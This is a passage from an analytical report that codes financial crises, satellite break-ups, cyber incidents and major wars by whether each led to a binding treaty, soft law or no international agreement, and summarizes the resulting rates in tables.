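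A month later, 25 of the EU's 27 members signed the treaty usually called the Fiscal Compact. It requires each euro-area state to put a balanced-budget rule into its own law, preferably its constitution. The annual deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy and for one-off measures, should not normally exceed 0.5% of GDP, or 1% if the state's debt is low. If one party takes another to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to adopt the rule, the court can eventually impose a fine of up to 0.1% of GDP.

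Creditors could insist on binding limits on deficits because they controlled the money. From March 2013, a state could get new help from the euro area's rescue fund only if it had ratified the Fiscal Compact. German politicians also needed to reassure voters and a parliament that were being asked to risk a large sum. Earlier EU deficit limits had not done so, partly because France and Germany had escaped sanctions in 2003 for breaking them. The promise of capital to the fund also had to be binding, because investors would not have lent to it otherwise.

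South Korea depended on foreign lenders in 1997 and accepted harsh conditions, but no new treaty resulted, probably because a lender already existed. The IMF, which states created at Bretton Woods in 1944, could negotiate terms with one borrower at a time, whereas the euro area had to build its own permanent fund.

Both treaties count as international agreements rather than EU legislation. Britain had blocked a change to the EU's own treaties in December 2011, so other member states negotiated separately, and each treaty bound only the states that ratified it. They are still weak evidence about the rest of the world, because the parties already shared a court and, in most cases, a currency. The Fiscal Compact has also been less strict in practice than its text, and the court has never fined a state under it.

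### The outcomes

One of the seven crises (14%) led to a binding agreement, and the other six led to soft law. The seven crises do not come from an independent list, and small changes in what is counted would change the rate. Counting the IMF amendment of 2010 would raise it to two in seven (29%). Adding the collapse of fixed exchange rates in 1971–73 instead would raise it to two in eight (25%), because IMF members approved a treaty amendment in 1976 that legalized floating currencies.

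| Event | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Herstatt, 1974 | Basel Committee, 1974; Concordat, 1975 | Soft law |
| Latin American debt crisis, 1982 | Basel Capital Accord, 1988 | Soft law |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Financial Stability Forum and its 12 standards, from 1999 | Soft law |
| Global financial crisis, 2007–09 | Financial Stability Board, 2009; Basel III, 2010 | Soft law |
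| Euro-area crisis, from 2009 | European Stability Mechanism treaty and Fiscal Compact, 2012 | New treaty |
| Market turmoil, March 2020 | FSB proposals on money market funds, 2021; window open until 2030 | Soft law |
| Bank failures, 2023 | Revised principles for bank supervision, 2024; window open until 2033 | Soft law |

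## Satellite debris and cyberattacks

None of the 14 satellite break-ups and cyberattacks on the two lists below is known to have led to a binding international agreement, and half led to no agreement of any kind. These results are weaker than those in banking, where regulators usually turned their voluntary standards into binding national law.

### How one break-up endangers every operator

Satellites in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres per second, so even a fragment a few centimetres wide can destroy one. A break-up scatters fragments into slightly different orbits, and within months they form a shell around the Earth that satellites from many countries must cross. Operators can steer around only the debris that ground stations track, mostly pieces larger than about 10 cm, and smaller pieces are far more numerous.

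How long the danger lasts depends mainly on altitude. Below about 500 km, the thin upper atmosphere drags most fragments down within a few years. Between 700 and 1,000 km, fragments stay up much longer because there is so little drag (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009). NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2023) gives lifetimes from a decade to over a century for most fragments of one satellite in a circular orbit at 850 km. Fragments can also hit other objects and create more debris. According to the European Space Agency (2025), debris would keep increasing even if all launches stopped.

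The event list comes from NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), which names six break-ups as major causes of changes in the catalogue of tracked objects over 20 years. Three of them are much better known than the others, which were explosions of an American weather satellite (2015) and two Chinese rocket stages (2022 and 2024).

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, at an altitude of about 860 km. By June 2023 trackers had catalogued 3,532 fragments, and 2,747 of them (78%) were still in orbit.

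On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian one, at an altitude of just under 800 km. The collision produced 2,372 catalogued fragments, just over half of which were still in orbit in June 2023.

Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite, at an altitude below 500 km on 15 November 2021. By June 2023, only 158 of the 1,788 catalogued fragments (9%) remained in orbit. But the debris endangered the seven people on the International Space Station, two of whom were Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. NASA reports that the debris also caused about a fifth of the daily collision warnings in 2022.

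### From debris guidelines to a test moratorium

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) adopted guidelines on debris in June 2007, five months after the Chinese test. Under these, states should avoid deliberately destroying satellites if this would leave long-lived debris. The test did not prompt the guidelines, which were already in draft and built on rules that space agencies had agreed among themselves in 2002, but it may have made objections harder to raise.

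COPUOS began work on broader guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2010. Histories often cite the Chinese test and the 2009 collision as reasons for this work. The committee agreed on the first 12 guidelines in 2016 and adopted the full set of 21 in June 2019. All are voluntary, and they cover matters such as sharing orbital data and checking for possible collisions. Both events count as having led to soft law because the committee agreed on the first 12 guidelines within ten years of each. This is a generous reading, since it did not formally adopt them until both ten-year windows had closed.

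The link is clearer for the Russian test. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air against satellites. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, attributes the pledge largely to the 2021 test. In *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, Sooi (2023) counted 37 countries that had made the pledge by October 2023, including the United States. By January 2025 the total was 38. China, Russia and India, the only other states to have destroyed satellites in such tests, had not joined.

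On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly passed *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, a resolution that calls on all states to commit not to conduct such tests. The vote was 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, and China and Russia voted against it. The resolution is not legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022).

The pledge covers only tests that destroy something. A state can still build these missiles and fire them at an empty point in space, as Russia did several times before 2021. It can also jam signals or hack a satellite's controls. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) describes 13 countries developing ways to interfere with satellites and says that only non-destructive methods are being used in current wars.

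### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canadian and American teams searched for months but recovered only a small part of the fuel.

Canada could already rely on the Liability Convention of 1972, which requires a state that launches an object to pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without accepting liability. This is the only known formal claim under the convention. For damage in orbit, the victim must prove fault. That would have been difficult after the 2009 collision, since no treaty required Russia to remove a dead satellite.

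In December 1992, almost 15 years after Cosmos 954 crashed, the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles on nuclear power in space. They call on states to assess a reactor's safety before launch and to warn other states if it is about to fall. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 does cover reactors in space, but Chernobyl prompted it, so Cosmos 954 is coded as "no agreement". It is outside the main count because NASA's list covers debris in orbit, and the danger from Cosmos 954 came from debris on the ground.

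### The consensus rule and the rivalry over weapons

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has more than 100 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text, which makes new treaties difficult. The committee drafted all five UN space treaties between 1967 and 1979 under the same rule, but it had fewer than 50 members then, and the United States and the Soviet Union could settle most questions between themselves. Many more countries now have satellites and interests to protect.

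The committee also leaves weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus too and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty to the Conference that would ban placing weapons in space. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban the ground-based missiles China had tested a year earlier. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States offered no alternative for years, then began promoting rules on behaviour instead. The test pledge was part of that change.

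China and Russia objected in turn that the 2022 resolution left states free to develop and keep the weapons. They were right, but their own draft had a similar gap, and each side has tended to favour rules that would mainly restrict the other. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* notes that Russia promotes arms control talks while testing and deploying such weapons. The General Assembly could adopt resolutions despite this dispute because it votes by majority, but its resolutions cannot oblige states to stop testing.

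### Eight cyber incidents

These eight well-known cases do not come from an independent list, and they leave out the 2026 intrusions by AI agents. Damage estimates are rough because many victims do not report their losses.

The ILOVEYOU worm spread from the Philippines in May 2000 through an email attachment disguised as a love letter. It infected millions of computers, and a common estimate of the damage is $10 billion. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case against the suspected author because no law there covered what he had done.

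In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital. For about three weeks, floods of junk traffic disabled the websites of banks, newspapers and government offices. Much of the traffic seemed to come from Russian sympathizers, but nobody proved that the Russian government was responsible, and Russia refused to help investigate.

Stuxnet, a computer program that researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by making them spin at damaging speeds while the control screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

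WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and demanded payment to release them. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The attackers, whom the United States and Britain identified as North Korean, used a method stolen from the US National Security Agency. Damage estimates are often around $4 billion.

NotPetya followed in June, entering companies through an update to Ukrainian tax software and permanently scrambling their data. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion, much of it to foreign firms such as the Danish shipping company Maersk. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The dispute over who was responsible also affected private contracts. Insurers refused to pay the American drug company Merck because they considered NotPetya an act of war, so Merck sued them.

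In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the compromised software, and the hackers used the back door to spy on a much smaller number, including several US government departments. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Governments had little basis for demanding a new rule, since most of them spy on each other and no treaty bans espionage in general.

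In May 2021, a criminal gang's ransomware attack led to a shutdown of several days at the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. That October, the United States convened more than 30 countries in the Counter Ransomware Initiative. Its members exchange information, and in 2023 many pledged that their governments would not pay ransoms.

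The last case was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. By one estimate, large American companies lost $5.4 billion directly. CrowdStrike corrected the update within hours, but repairing the computers took much longer. Customers sued for compensation, but no known international agreement followed.

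### The eleven norms and the permanent forum

Russia first raised information security at the UN in 1998, and groups of government experts met from 2004. In July 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime.

Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should protect their own critical infrastructure, help others whose infrastructure is under attack, and cooperate against criminals and terrorists. They should also keep supply chains secure, report software flaws responsibly, respect human rights, consider all the evidence before blaming anyone, and work together for stability.

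On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow a set of norms for their conduct in cyberspace. That same day, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. Western governments later attributed the attack to Russia, which had agreed to the norms. The norms do not provide for any investigation or penalty.

The attack on Estonia is coded as having led to soft law because writers on the UN talks often say it made governments take the talks more seriously. The case that Stuxnet led to soft law is weaker, so it is coded as "no agreement".

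The next group of experts began work in 2016 but disagreed about how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies in cyberspace. It gave up in June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry and a few days before NotPetya, so an ongoing emergency did not persuade the experts to compromise. In 2018 France launched the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration that many governments and companies have signed. WannaCry and NotPetya were much of the background to it, and both are coded as having led to soft law, again rather generously.

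States agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements there, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments mostly think states should first apply existing rules.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that the forum has inherited this dispute, along with a consensus rule that gives every state a veto in practice. It adds that earlier groups compromised partly because their mandates were about to expire, whereas a permanent body has no such deadline. States have also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part. The most realistic results for the next few years are modest, such as making a directory of emergency contacts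 work in a crisis.

### Two cybercrime conventions

States have adopted two treaties on cybercrime, but neither passes the tracing test for any of the eight incidents.

The Council of Europe, an organization separate from the EU, began drafting the Budapest Convention in 1997. It published a draft in April 2000, shortly before ILOVEYOU spread, and opened the convention for signature in November 2001. Parties must criminalize hacking and similar acts, preserve electronic evidence quickly and help each other's investigators. The worm exposed the kind of legal gap that the convention closes and may have won the project some support, but it did not start the project. The convention entered into force in 2004 and has about 80 parties, including the United States but not Russia, China or India.

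Russia disliked the Budapest Convention, partly because it lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without going through that country's government. It had sought a UN alternative since at least 2010. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* confirms that Russia initiated the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, although the result is much narrower than Russia wanted. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024 after almost five years of talks. Besides hacking, it covers online fraud, the sexual exploitation of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Human rights groups worry that governments could use its powers to collect evidence against critics.

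The UN Convention against Cybercrime needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports that the convention had 95 signatories but only three ratifications by early November 2026. The three countries, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, had all ratified it by April. In May, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database, did not list the United States as a signatory.

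Both conventions resemble the treaties on hijacking. They require governments to prosecute private criminals but do not restrict the governments' own hackers. This makes them easier to agree on, but also means they do little about attacks such as Stuxnet and NotPetya.

### Why neither field has a treaty against attacks

Disputes over who carried out a cyberattack are a serious obstacle to binding agreements. After the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007, ICAO could order an investigation, but no comparable body investigates cyberattacks. Much of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies that do not want to reveal how they got it, and the accused government can deny involvement. This is less of a problem in space, because several countries can detect a missile destroying a satellite, and both China and Russia admitted their tests within days or weeks.

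Verification is also hard for most of the weapons concerned. A satellite that can approach another to repair it could also damage it, and a missile built to stop other missiles can hit a satellite. Cyber weapons are even harder to inspect, because they are easy to copy and hide. If a state showed one to inspectors, the targets could fix the flaw it relies on.

A ban on destructive anti-satellite tests would avoid the problems of secrecy and verification. The US State Department called the US pledge not to conduct such tests "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). States would also give up little, because the tests have little military value, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The Partial Test Ban Treaty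 of 1963 made a similar bargain. It banned the nuclear tests that were easiest to detect and let states keep the weapons. But there is still no treaty on anti-satellite tests, so secrecy and verification cannot fully explain the lack of agreements.

The major powers' wish to keep these weapons seems more important. Most treaties on oil spills and toxic waste mainly restrict companies, while a treaty against attacks on satellites or computer networks would restrict armed forces and intelligence agencies. Governments did accept a limit on their armed forces in Article 3 *bis*, but armies don't need to shoot down airliners to win wars.

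The harm so far may also have been too limited to prompt a treaty. None of the six break-ups killed anyone, and the losses from cyberattacks have been mostly financial. A collision that killed the crew of a space station could make governments more willing to accept a treaty, although other disasters suggest that even this would not guarantee one.

### The outcomes

None of the six satellite break-ups and none of the eight cyber incidents led to a binding agreement. If the Budapest Convention were counted as a result of the ILOVEYOU worm, the rate for cyber incidents would rise to 13% (one in eight). In both fields, the period in which an agreement would count has not yet ended for several events.

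| Satellite event | Fragments catalogued by June 2023 | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese test, 2007 | 3,532 | First sustainability guidelines, 2016 (shared) | Soft law |
| Iridium–Cosmos collision, 2009 | 2,372 | First sustainability guidelines, 2016 (shared) | Soft law |
| NOAA 16 explosion, 2015 | 458 | None traced | No agreement |
| Russian test, 2021 | 1,788 | Test pledges and UN resolution, 2022; window open until 2031 | Soft law |
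| Chinese rocket stage, 2022 | 781 | None traced; window open until 2032 | No agreement |
| Chinese rocket stage, 2024 | Later event | None traced; window open until 2034 | No agreement |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 (not counted) | Fell to Earth | None within ten years; UN principles, 1992 | No agreement |

| Cyber incident | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | None traced; Budapest Convention already in draft | No agreement |
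| Estonia, 2007 | UN norms, 2015 | Soft law |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | None traced | No agreement |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Paris Call, 2018 (shared); window open until 2027 | Soft law |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Paris Call, 2018 (shared); window open until 2027 | Soft law |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | None traced; window open until 2030 | No agreement |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2021; window open until 2031 | Soft law |
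| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | None traced; window open until 2034 | No agreement |

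## The world wars

After each world war, governments signed treaties that restricted war itself, though they have so far refused to bind their armed forces in space and cyberspace. The Correlates of War data include nine wars between states since 1816 in which more than 200,000 combatants died, if Japan's 1937 invasion of China counts as part of the Second World War. Five of the nine led to a binding agreement.

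For wars, the ten-year window starts when the fighting ends, but agreements that states adopted during the war also count. Peace terms between the two sides and military alliances do not count.

### After 1918

In the last of his Fourteen Points, in January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson called for an association of nations that would guarantee the independence of great and small states alike, as Gamble, Ku and Strayer recall in *Human-Centric International Law*. Bournemouth University's *Post WWI* traces the idea to an essay Immanuel Kant published in 1795.

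The Treaty of Versailles of June 1919 contained the Covenant of the new League of Nations. Members promised to respect each other's territory, to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after a decision before going to war. The treaty also created the International Labour Organization, in which governments, employers and unions write conventions on working conditions. Governments created it because they wanted to reward workers for their part in the war and feared that revolution would spread from Russia.

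Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of August 1928, signed less than three months before the ten-year window closed, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Neither agreement created a body to enforce it.

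### After 1945

Allied governments adopted the first major agreements before the Second World War ended. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to Gamble and colleagues, they wanted to avoid the high tariffs and ruinous exchange rates that had damaged trade after 1918. They were therefore responding to the economic failures between the wars as much as to the war itself.

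Each member of the Fund had to keep its currency within 1% of a fixed rate against the dollar, which the United States would exchange for gold at $35 an ounce. A country short of foreign currency could borrow from the Fund instead of devaluing. It could change its rate by up to 10% on its own but needed the Fund's consent for a larger change. The planners also wanted an international trade organization. That project failed, but a 1947 trade agreement partly took its place and later developed into the World Trade Organization.

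In June 1945, 50 states signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco. It bans the threat or use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. The Council can order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. The Genocide Convention, adopted in December 1948, requires states to prevent and punish attempts to destroy national, ethnic, racial or religious groups. In August 1949 states adopted four Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians.

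### Whether the number of treaties rose

Any burst of treaty-making set off by the wars should appear in yearly treaty counts. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) assembled about 77,000 treaties signed since 1800 for *Hegemonic Globalization*, of which 6,009 had more than two parties.

| Period | Multilateral treaties | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1917 | 1,381 | 12 |
| 1918–1944 | 363 | 13 |
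| 1945–2020 | 4,265 | 56 |

The average rate of treaty-making was four times as high after 1945 as between 1918 and 1944, but this does not show that the war caused a burst of treaties. Treaty-making collapsed during both wars and grew rapidly only from the 1950s onward, with peaks in the 1970s and 1990s. By then decolonization had created dozens of new states that could sign treaties. The figures for the three periods also come from different sources, which may explain part of the increase.

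An older collection by the political scientists Denemark and Hoffmann covers about 7,000 multilateral treaties from 1596 to 1995. In *The Production Sites of Multilateral Treaties*, Van der Wusten, Denemark and colleagues (2007) found that the number of treaties grew nearly exponentially between about 1820 and 1960. The two largest dips came during the world wars, and the number quickly returned to its earlier path after each, so they call the growth "crisis interrupted".

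If governments had merely postponed their ordinary business during the wars, the number of treaties should have risen above the trend for a few years afterwards as they caught up. Neither study describes such an excess. The years after 1945 were exceptional for the importance of their treaties rather than the number, but a count misses this because it gives the UN Charter the same weight as a postal agreement.

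### Why states agreed

A country that wins a major war has more power than it can expect to keep. Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* that the order such a winner can build depends on its ability to make commitments and restrain its power. By joining institutions that also bind it, a winner reassures weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. They are then more willing to accept rules that suit the winner, and those rules may last after its power has faded. Talbert (2019), in a review of the book, summarizes its finding as the paradox that winners did best when they limited themselves.

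Bretton Woods fits this argument well. The British economist John Maynard Keynes proposed a much larger fund than the one eventually created, and his would also have put pressure on countries with trade surpluses. The United States, which had the largest surplus and most of the money, refused, and the final agreement mostly followed the American plan. The United States received almost a third of the votes in the new International Monetary Fund, but it also accepted rules on its own currency.

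The argument works less well for the years after 1918. The American Senate kept the United States out of the League that its own president had designed. Germany, Italy and Japan voluntarily joined the first signatories of the Kellogg–Briand Pact. Ikenberry also has only a few post-war settlements to compare, and the historian J. M. Roberts complained that the book needed more history (Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*).

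Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant power leads to more treaties overall. Broner and colleagues found that being a leading power raises a country's share of the world's new treaties by five to eight percentage points, but that share can rise while the total stays the same. In *The Map of Multilateral Treaty-Making 1600-2000* (2011), Hoffmann, Yonten and colleagues found that the rise and decline of leading powers had no consistent effect.

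The wars had also removed institutions that might have resisted change. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) describes moments when the old order is swept away. By 1945 the League barely functioned and the gold standard had collapsed, so few governments defended either. But not every agreement required old institutions to disappear. The Red Cross survived the war, and the Geneva Conventions built on its earlier work.

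Preparation mattered in nearly every case. American and British officials had worked on the Bretton Woods plans for years, and the great powers had drafted most of the UN Charter by October 1944. The Red Cross had a draft on protecting civilians in 1934, but the war prevented the conference planned for 1940.

Gamble and colleagues write that the victors of the Second World War were horrified by the killings in Nazi-controlled Europe and Japanese-occupied Asia and determined to prevent others. Public revulsion is the most obvious explanation for the Genocide Convention, but it cannot explain the details of exchange-rate policy.

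If a disaster left the great powers intact and at odds, none of them could dictate terms, and most existing institutions would survive. Preparation and revulsion would still be possible, and they were enough to produce agreements in 1948 and 1949, when the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the Genocide and Geneva Conventions despite the crisis over Berlin. Those conventions mostly prohibited conduct that both had condemned in their defeated enemies, and neither government had to admit foreign inspectors or give up a weapon. The 1949 conference declined to consider a Soviet resolution against atomic weapons.

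### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people by the end of the year. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states to plan international control.

In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that the American and British lead would last only three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought that only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Their ideas shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mainly the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

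The report proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants itself. If a government then opened its own mine, that alone would be a clear violation. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the authority also had to do research, because an agency that only enforced the rules would not know enough to recognize new threats.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He had added a provision to it for swift punishment of violators, which no state could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with a convention to ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. The two plans differed on three points.

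- **Inspection:** Baruch wanted international inspectors to look for violations inside every country. The Soviet Union objected that this could not be reconciled with its national security (Time). *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an early analysis, argues that Soviet leaders saw the exclusion of foreign observers as one of their main strategic defences. American bombers would have found a map of Soviet factories very useful.
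- **Timing:** The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories while only the Americans had the weapon. Gromyko wanted the ban first and would consider controls only afterwards, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The United States would then have had to destroy its bombs without any way to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.
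- **The veto:** The Soviet Union usually faced a hostile majority in the Security Council and relied on its veto there. The veto had also made the UN Charter acceptable to the great powers a year earlier, so Baruch was asking for the removal of a safeguard they had only just obtained. He gained little by asking, since a great power that broke the treaty would hardly have submitted because it lost a vote.

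On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report of the time reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

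A plan without the veto clause would probably have failed too. Documents from Stalin's archive show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable (University of Maryland, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*). Most of these papers date from the last three months of 1946 (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*), so they are weaker evidence about the first Soviet reaction in June. But neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months (OSTI). The United States also tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks.

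The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed a shocking event, made a detailed proposal and had a new organization to discuss it. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had to depend on its main rival for its safety. The two countries accepted no joint limit on nuclear testing until the partial ban of 1963.

### Korea, Vietnam and Iran–Iraq

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council, so the Council could call on members to help the South. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action. In November the General Assembly passed a resolution that created a procedure for it to recommend collective measures when a veto deadlocks the Council, and that asked members to keep troops available. The Korean War is coded as soft law because of this resolution, though that classification is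 generous.

The Vietnam War contributed to the two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions adopted in June 1977. They ban indiscriminate bombing, give more protection to guerrilla fighters and extend the rules for civil wars. Wars of independence in Africa and elsewhere were just as important to the negotiations. A 1976 convention against manipulating the environment as a weapon is more closely linked to Vietnam because it followed revelations that American aircraft had seeded clouds there to wash out supply routes.

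Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran, and its chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. The Chemical Weapons Convention of January 1993 bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and lets inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice. Talks had begun before the war, but the Iraqi attacks made them more urgent. The Soviet Union's acceptance of such inspections in 1987 was at least as important, because it removed an objection much like the one the Soviets had made to the Baruch Plan.

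The four other wars took place in the 19th century. After the Crimean War, states agreed in the Paris Declaration of 1856 to abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade. The declaration was binding despite its name. The Franco-Prussian War led to an 1874 draft code on the conduct of war, which governments never ratified.

### Claims from the war in Ukraine

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council set up a commission that eventually used Iraqi oil revenue to pay about $52 billion to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Russia can veto any similar plan for Ukraine, so other governments have had to act without the Council.

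On 16 December 2025, 34 states and the European Union signed a convention to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine, and Greece signed three days later. Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026) explains that the commission will decide how much compensation is due for damage from Russia's invasion. A register in operation since 2024 had already recorded 86,000 claims. States still have to create a fund to pay them, and Russia has not agreed to contribute.

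Before the convention takes effect, 25 signatories must ratify it, and together they must have provided at least half of the register's 2025 budget (Bereziuk, *Compensation for Damage caused by the Russian Aggression*, 2026). Ukraine ratified it in April 2026. By 1 October only ten of the required 25 had ratified it, though about ten more had told Ukraine they would do so soon (ZMINA, *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10*, 2026). The United States, Canada and Japan support the register but did not sign the convention in December. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a separate tribunal to try leaders for the crime of aggression.

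### The outcomes

Five of the nine wars (56%) led to binding agreements, including four of the five fought in the 20th century (80%). These rates apply only to the deadliest wars. The Correlates of War data include more than 90 wars between states, and most are not known to have led to a general treaty. But the first Geneva Convention followed a much smaller war, fought in Italy in 1859, so size alone does not determine whether a war leads to an agreement.

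| War | Combatant deaths | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Over 16 million | Bretton Woods agreements, 1944; UN Charter, 1945; Genocide Convention, 1948; Geneva Conventions, 1949 | New treaty |
| First World War | 8.6 million | League Covenant and ILO, 1919; Geneva Protocol, 1925; Kellogg–Briand Pact, 1928 | New treaty |
| Iran–Iraq, 1980–88 | 1.25 million | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | New treaty |
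| Vietnam, 1965–75 | 1 million | Environmental modification convention, 1976; Additional Protocols, 1977 | New treaty |
| Korea, 1950–53 | 0.9 million | UN resolution on collective measures, 1950 | Soft law |
| Paraguay, 1864–70 | 310,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| Russia–Turkey, 1877–78 | 285,000 | None traced apart from peace terms | No agreement |
| Crimea, 1853–56 | 264,000 | Paris Declaration, 1856 | New treaty |
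| Franco-Prussian, 1870–71 | 204,000 | Draft code on the conduct of war, 1874 | Soft law |
| Italy, 1859 (not counted) | About 20,000 | First Geneva Convention, 1864 | New treaty |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 (not counted separately) | Mostly civilians | None within ten years; Baruch Plan failed | No agreement |
| Ukraine, from 2022 (not counted) | Not in the data | Claims commission convention, 2025 (not in force) | New treaty |

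## What share of the catastrophes led to binding agreements

States adopted a binding agreement after 13 (17%) of the 78 peacetime catastrophes on the main event lists. They adopted only soft law after 19 (24%) and nothing after the other 46 (59%). These figures are this report's own count, so they depend on the coding decisions in the preceding sections.

| Domain | Events | New treaty | Binding amendment | Soft law | No agreement | Binding share |
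|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 7 | 1 (14%) | 0 | 2 (29%) | 4 (57%) | 14% |
| Tanker spills | 20 | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) | 0 | 17 (85%) | 15% |
| Epidemics | 9 | 1 (11%) | 0 | 2 (22%) | 6 (67%) | 11% |
| Toxic waste and chemicals | 11 | 6 (55%) | 0 | 1 (9%) | 4 (36%) | 55% |
| Airliners shot down | 10 | 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 8 (80%) | 10% |
| Financial crises | 7 | 1 (14%) | 0 | 6 (86%) | 0 | 14% |
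| Satellite break-ups | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 0% |
| Cyber incidents | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) | 0% |
| All eight domains | 78 | 11 (14%) | 2 (3%) | 19 (24%) | 46 (59%) | 17% |
| Wars (separate) | 9 | 5 (56%) | 0 | 2 (22%) | 2 (22%) | 56% |

Thirteen catastrophes led to binding agreements (1 + 3 + 1 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0, in the order of the table). Six of the 13 involved toxic waste and chemicals. In the other seven domains combined, seven of 67 catastrophes (10%) led to binding agreements.

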